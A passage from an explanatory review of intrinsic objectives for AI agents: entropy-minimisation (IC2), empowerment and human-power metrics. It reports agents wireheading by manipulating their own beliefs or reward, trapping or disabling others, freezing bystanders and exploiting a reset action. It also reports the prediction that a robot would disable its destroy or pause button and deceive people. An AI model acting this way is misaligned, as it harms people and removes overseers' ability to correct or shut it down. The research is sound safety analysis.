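A model can also represent an object too coarsely. If it distinguishes only the left and right halves of the busy room, the entropy of the averaged belief is 1 bit instead of 2 for both hiding and watching. If it records only that the particle is somewhere in the busy room, every policy scores zero, and the agent has no reason to stop the particle.

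In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) argue that deciding what to represent comes before learning how it behaves. In one experiment, simulated agents had to discover causal rules and could choose coarse, medium or fine readings, but finer readings were noisier. Agents that chose the level of detail by information gain recovered the rules less accurately than agents that chose it by how much it would help them achieve goals. On new tasks, the information-gain agents had an accuracy of 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for the goal-based agents.

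But the second approach depends on which goals the agent considers. In another experiment, a language model proposed new concepts along with goals for testing them. One of the final tasks required the agent to put two objects next to two others, but every goal proposed in training involved a single object or the agent's own state. Even if the language model proposed the concept "next to", testing it on those goals could not show that it was useful. All the methods that Dai and colleagues tested succeeded less than 15% of the time on this task.

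IC2 represents things mainly according to how much they help to reconstruct images, which favours large, bright objects. The model treats each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, as having a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a distant object covers four pixels, differs from the background by 0.2 in each of three colours, and jumps at random between four positions. The penalty for leaving it out of the reconstruction is 12 × 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.24 in natural-log units, or about 0.35 bits per image. The penalty for tracking it is 2 bits per image, from corrections to the model's predictions. Leaving the object out therefore gives the smaller penalty, however important the object is. In the small TwoRoom each cell fills about 100 pixels, so the penalty for leaving out a particle is much larger.

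IC2's exploration policy may not help with such an object. The policy looks for situations where versions of the model make different predictions, and if the latent state doesn't include the object, their predictions won't differ over it. Exploration gathers more data, which can correct a model trained on too little, but it won't necessarily make the model represent an object that was already in its data.

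Training a representation for control changes what it leaves out. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that representations learned through empowerment capture only the aspects of an environment relevant to control. Such a representation would leave out a large, bright distraction that the agent can't affect. But it could also leave out a storm because the agent can't stop it, and the agent would then have no reason to build a shelter.

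### Corrupting the agent's own inference

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might try to change those beliefs without changing the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines when an agent would have a reason to influence the model that produces its beliefs, which depends on how the agent plans. An agent that expects its future choices to depend on its future model may try to preserve the present one, since a different model could lead it to pursue something else, but it has no such reason if it plans as though the present model will guide all its future choices.

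These results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They cover agents with a task, and the paper leaves the incentives created by intrinsic objectives to future work.

Two features of IC2 limit the most direct kind of corruption. First, the policy's training signal doesn't adjust the model. If it did, the easiest way to raise the reward might be to make the latent state the same for every image, so that beliefs never changed. Rhinehart and colleagues kept policy and model training separate to make the method simpler to implement, and note that earlier work combined them. Second, IC2 updates the model between episodes, while the policy learns to maximise reward within one. The policy's behaviour affects the model's training data, but a change to the model in the next episode doesn't increase the policy's reward in the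 current one.

The agent can still control what its model receives. If it covers its camera and its belief settles into an even spread over the possible states, its IC2 reward rises to the maximum. Hibbard's agent had a reason to avoid the delusion box because losing track of the hidden variable lowered its utility, but losing track does not lower the IC2 reward once the agent's uncertainty is constant.

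Zamboni and colleagues found a related problem, which they call the hallucination problem, in agents that maximise the entropy of the states they believe they visit. If an agent stands still in one of four identical rooms and considers each room equally likely, the entropy calculated from its beliefs is 2 bits, although the entropy of the states it actually visits is zero. They therefore subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs from the objective. In small grid environments, with 16 runs per method, agents with the penalty either learned faster or covered the true states more evenly than agents without it.

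Zamboni and colleagues reward variety over the episode and penalise uncertainty at each step, so their agents can gain by inferring variety that isn't there. IC2 has roughly the opposite objective, with the reward and penalty swapped, so an IC2 agent can gain by failing to detect variety.

Removing IC2's bonus for uncertainty would fix this problem but would not prevent false certainty. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a particle stops moving when it is out of sight. An agent that looks at the particle once and then hides will be certain of the particle's position at every later step. Its averaged belief will have almost no entropy, as if it had stopped the particle. Training can correct this error only if an agent goes back to look, which is one reason to train a separate exploration policy.

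*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a badly designed reward from wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the process that measures its reward. Its remedy for wireheading is to prevent agents from controlling their reward signals. That is difficult with an intrinsic objective, because the signal comes from the agent's observations and beliefs, and the agent's actions affect both.

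### Stability without value

Even with a perfect model and a reward that matches the stated aim, an agent would treat useful and harmful changes alike. In the two-room example, the scores would be the same whether the particle were a loose cart about to hit something or a delivery robot doing its job. The agent would get the best score by stopping it in both cases.

Predictable change also counts against the agent, as with the particle that moved in a fixed order. An agent with the stated aim would stop a clock even if it always knew the time. It could also get the maximum IC2 reward by losing all track of the time.

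A defender can reply that useful processes often prevent disorder, but an agent that looks far enough ahead would protect only those whose loss would raise the entropy overall. Suppose a heating pump keeps a building at a constant temperature and is on half the time, which contributes 1 bit. If stopping the pump would make the temperature vary at random between four equally likely levels, the entropy would rise to 2 bits, so the agent would do better to leave the pump running. But if the building would simply become cold and stay cold, stopping the pump would lower the entropy to zero.

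The objective therefore protects the pump only when its failure would cause continuing disorder. It gives no such protection to a process that is valuable because it produces variety, such as a printing press that prints different books. Rhinehart and colleagues say it would be useful to identify environments where IC2 may be undesirable, and their own examples involve other robots and living things.

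### Adding a task or a preference

One remedy is to add a reward for what the designer wants. In the pump example, an agent that minimises the entropy of its averaged belief would keep the pump running if it received more than 1 bit of reward per step for a warm building. The reward must be larger when the useful process creates more variety. A machine that spends equal time in 1,024 states contributes 10 bits of entropy, so an agent that could stop it and keep everything else still would need more than 10 bits of reward per step to leave it running.

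The designer can also apply the objective only to selected parts of the environment, as Ji and colleagues did when they measured empowerment over a ball or an inventory. This is harder with IC2 because its latent variables have no preset meanings, so the designer would first have to find out which of them represent the pump.

Adopting either remedy means accepting that minimising the entropy of an inferred state can't identify what is worth keeping. Rhinehart and colleagues present this minimisation as a general-purpose objective, but they also hope that agents trained on it will learn skills for later tasks. Adding a task is consistent with that second purpose, but anyone who hoped that the objective alone would make an agent look after its environment has to concede more.

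A task reward may also fail to produce the intended behaviour, even when the best policy under the combined reward completes the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a different intrinsic reward. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three internal needs, for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors, and it received a reward for reducing them. The needs grew over time, but one action reset them all to zero.

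The intrinsic reward at each step was the fall in D, the sum of the squares of the three needs, so the total was D at the start minus D at the end. Each need started at 0.5, which limited the total to 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, the most an agent could earn if it ignored the task. For 200 layouts of the environment, Metoyer found policies that earned at least 1.46 by completing the task and using the reset action, so giving up was never the best policy.

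Agents trained with PPO still mostly failed when they could reset, learning the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action. Their policies remained close to random, so the reset action seems to have interfered with learning rather than led them to a better strategy. In one comparison, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, but in only 1 of 20 with the resettable intrinsic reward added. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run, but agents succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01.

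## What happens to other agents and people

Unlike particles and boxes, other agents and people choose what to do, often for reasons an observer can't see, so they are hard to predict. They also act on the same environment, so one agent can gain control by reducing another's.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots in one environment had rewards like IC2, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because that would remove its uncertainty about them. They add that without safeguards, an agent might also trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that it could avoid more uncertainty by cooperating with them. These are predictions, since their own agents trapped a box and shot video-game monsters but never shared an environment with another learning agent.

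Other agents are safe from an agent that minimises the entropy of its averaged belief only if they prevent more disorder than they cause, like the heating pump in the previous section. Suppose another robot moves at random among four rooms, which adds 2 bits of entropy, but also holds three particles still in places the agent can't reach. If each particle would add 2 bits once loose, disabling the robot would remove 2 bits and add 6, so the agent does better to leave it alone. A small child probably causes more disorder than it prevents, and so wouldn't be safe.

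Being predictable wouldn't protect anyone either. A nurse who spends equal time in each of four wards, always in the same order like the particle, would still add 2 bits of entropy.

### Agents that maximise their own empowerment

An agent that maximises empowerment has a different problem with its neighbours, because their actions make the results of its own actions harder to tell apart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. In one dimension, an agent's empowerment is then

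½ log₂(1 + signal power ÷ (noise power + interference power))

If the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, interference 4 times as powerful as the noise cuts the agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 1.

The algorithm finds the best distribution of actions for each agent in turn, given the others' current distributions, and repeats this until no agent could gain by changing only its own distribution. Each agent then acts to maximise its own empowerment, assuming that the others do nothing in the meantime.

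In the first experiment, two pendulums each had a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined their tips. Each agent's empowerment measured only its influence over its own pendulum's angle 1.3 seconds later. The researchers varied the strength of both motors and recorded which pendulums came within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restrained the weaker one. When the motors had similar strength, both pendulums could rise together, although each agent generally had less empowerment than when one dominated.

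The paper calls these outcomes dominance hierarchies and cooperation. Neither agent planned for the other's response, so these terms describe results, not strategies. The weaker agent still lost control, even though nobody had designed the stronger one to take it.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With no other influence, they soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

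In later experiments, some agents maximised another agent's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum did this for the left-hand one, the left-hand pendulum could stand upright with motors too weak for it to do so alone. In a flock of 100 agents, all but one maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the flow, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction.

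### Helping one person at another's expense

Several researchers have proposed that an AI system should maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig describe two early versions in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested that three rules of thumb about empowerment could replace Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules meant to keep robots from harming people. One of the three is to keep the human's empowerment high. In 2020, Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward, using the variety of reachable final states as a stand-in for the channel capacity. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. For example, it can open a locked door and let the person decide whether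 to go through.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves one user. All three were simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one whenever they reached it. The assistant learned over episodes of 50 steps, and its reward never included the bystander.

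Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulation at each step. In the simulation, the bystander makes a random first move, and everyone then moves at random until three steps have passed. The estimate is the mutual information between the first move and the bystander's final position. Boxes can sharply lower this kind of measure. For example, if the bystander has five equally likely moves, including staying still, the mutual information for a single step on an open grid is 2.32 bits. If boxes block three of the four neighbouring cells, four of the five moves leave the bystander in place, and the figure falls to 0.72 bits.

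The experiment covered 100 layouts at each of four levels of ability. At each level, one assistant maximised the user's empowerment and another helped the user reach a particular goal. A layout counted as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
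|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Most of these percentages are hard to interpret because the paper counts any loss, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might still do worse than the random one in about half of the layouts. The 96% is clearly more than chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

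In one of the layouts where the bystander lost most, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began boxed into a corner. The assistant took nothing from the bystander but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that spot and the assistant had no reason to help.

As a remedy, they rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts, in which a person had to fetch a key before entering a goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible. The assistant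 also has to know what actions every bystander could take, which would be difficult in a crowd.

### Empowerment without success

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any of their goals, even with no bystanders. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can either connect the person to a board of seven switches, which blocks the way to every goal, or disable the switches and let the person reach the goals.

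With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board. This is the same problem as the agent with the panel of buttons, except that here a person ends up with the switches.

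Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The sum covers every goal g on a list of things the person might want. V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, allowing for their mistakes, their limited information and what other people do. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

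Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that a person can reliably achieve. Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving any of four goals has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. In the example with the switches, the sum is 0 when the robot connects the board and 4 when it lets the person reach the goals, so a robot maximising this measure would let the person reach the goals.

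Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show the difference more simply with two goals. We can picture their example as a drinks machine with a button for tea and a button for coffee. The person is equally likely to want either and presses the matching button. The machine delivers the drink with probability 0.9 and otherwise delivers nothing. Seeing the drink reveals what the person wanted, while seeing no drink leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between the person's goal and the result is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 bits.

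Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. You can still infer just as much from the result about what the person wanted, so the mutual information is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the buttons still determine the drinks just as reliably. But the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula falls from 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 to 0.

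The example assumes that the person keeps acting in the same way. With only two buttons, they would probably soon learn to press the other one. The assumption is more plausible for complicated controls, or for controls that people use only in emergencies. Until the person learned, an assistant that maximised either kind of information would have no reason to fix the wiring.

### Sharing power between people

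When there are several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their power into a single reward for the robot:

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^η

The sum is over people, and setting η slightly above 1 discourages the robot from trading people's power at one time for power at another. At any one moment, the robot does better when the sum is smaller. A person with 0 bits contributes 1, a person with 1 bit contributes ½ and a person with 2 bits contributes ¼. Each further bit reduces the sum by less, so the robot usually gains more by helping people who have little power.

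Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person alone contributes 1, so the total is more than 1 however powerful the other person becomes.

By our calculation, this protection fails when several people benefit. If four people have 1 bit each, the sum is 4 × ½ = 2. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other three rise to 2 bits, the sum falls to 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75, which the robot would count as an improvement. A designer could make the formula more averse to inequality, but would have to decide how many people's gains can justify one person's loss.

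Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of requirements. One is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must count as an improvement, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that a person's power may depend only on how attainable goals are, not on what the goals are. Being able to reach a hospital therefore counts the same as being able to reach a broom cupboard. Their working hypothesis is that a system can be both safe and useful without taking a view on people's goals. Someone still has to list the possible goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of list.

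### Predictions about more capable systems

The 2025 paper tests its measure in one small simulation. A person wants to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot doesn't know this. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but the simulation has only one person, so it doesn't test how a robot would share power among several people.

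Heitzig and Potham derive all their other claims about behaviour by applying their formulas to simplified situations. For example, they predict that the robot would limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. The best number is roughly e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person chooses well, so the robot would offer about 19 options when β is 3. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. They also expect their robot to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

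But Heitzig and Potham also predict that a robot that did research and shared its findings could become more powerful than the people it was helping, because it might be the only one able to use some of those findings. They expect that a robot with both a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it considered itself very useful to people, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because the robot would do these things only when doing so increased people's overall power. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

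They also predict that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people achieve more of their possible goals. This measure could therefore count a change that leaves a person worse off as a gain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. In one of its examples, a user comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. That user could still do everything they could do before the conversation, so neither their empowerment nor the number of goals they can achieve need have fallen.
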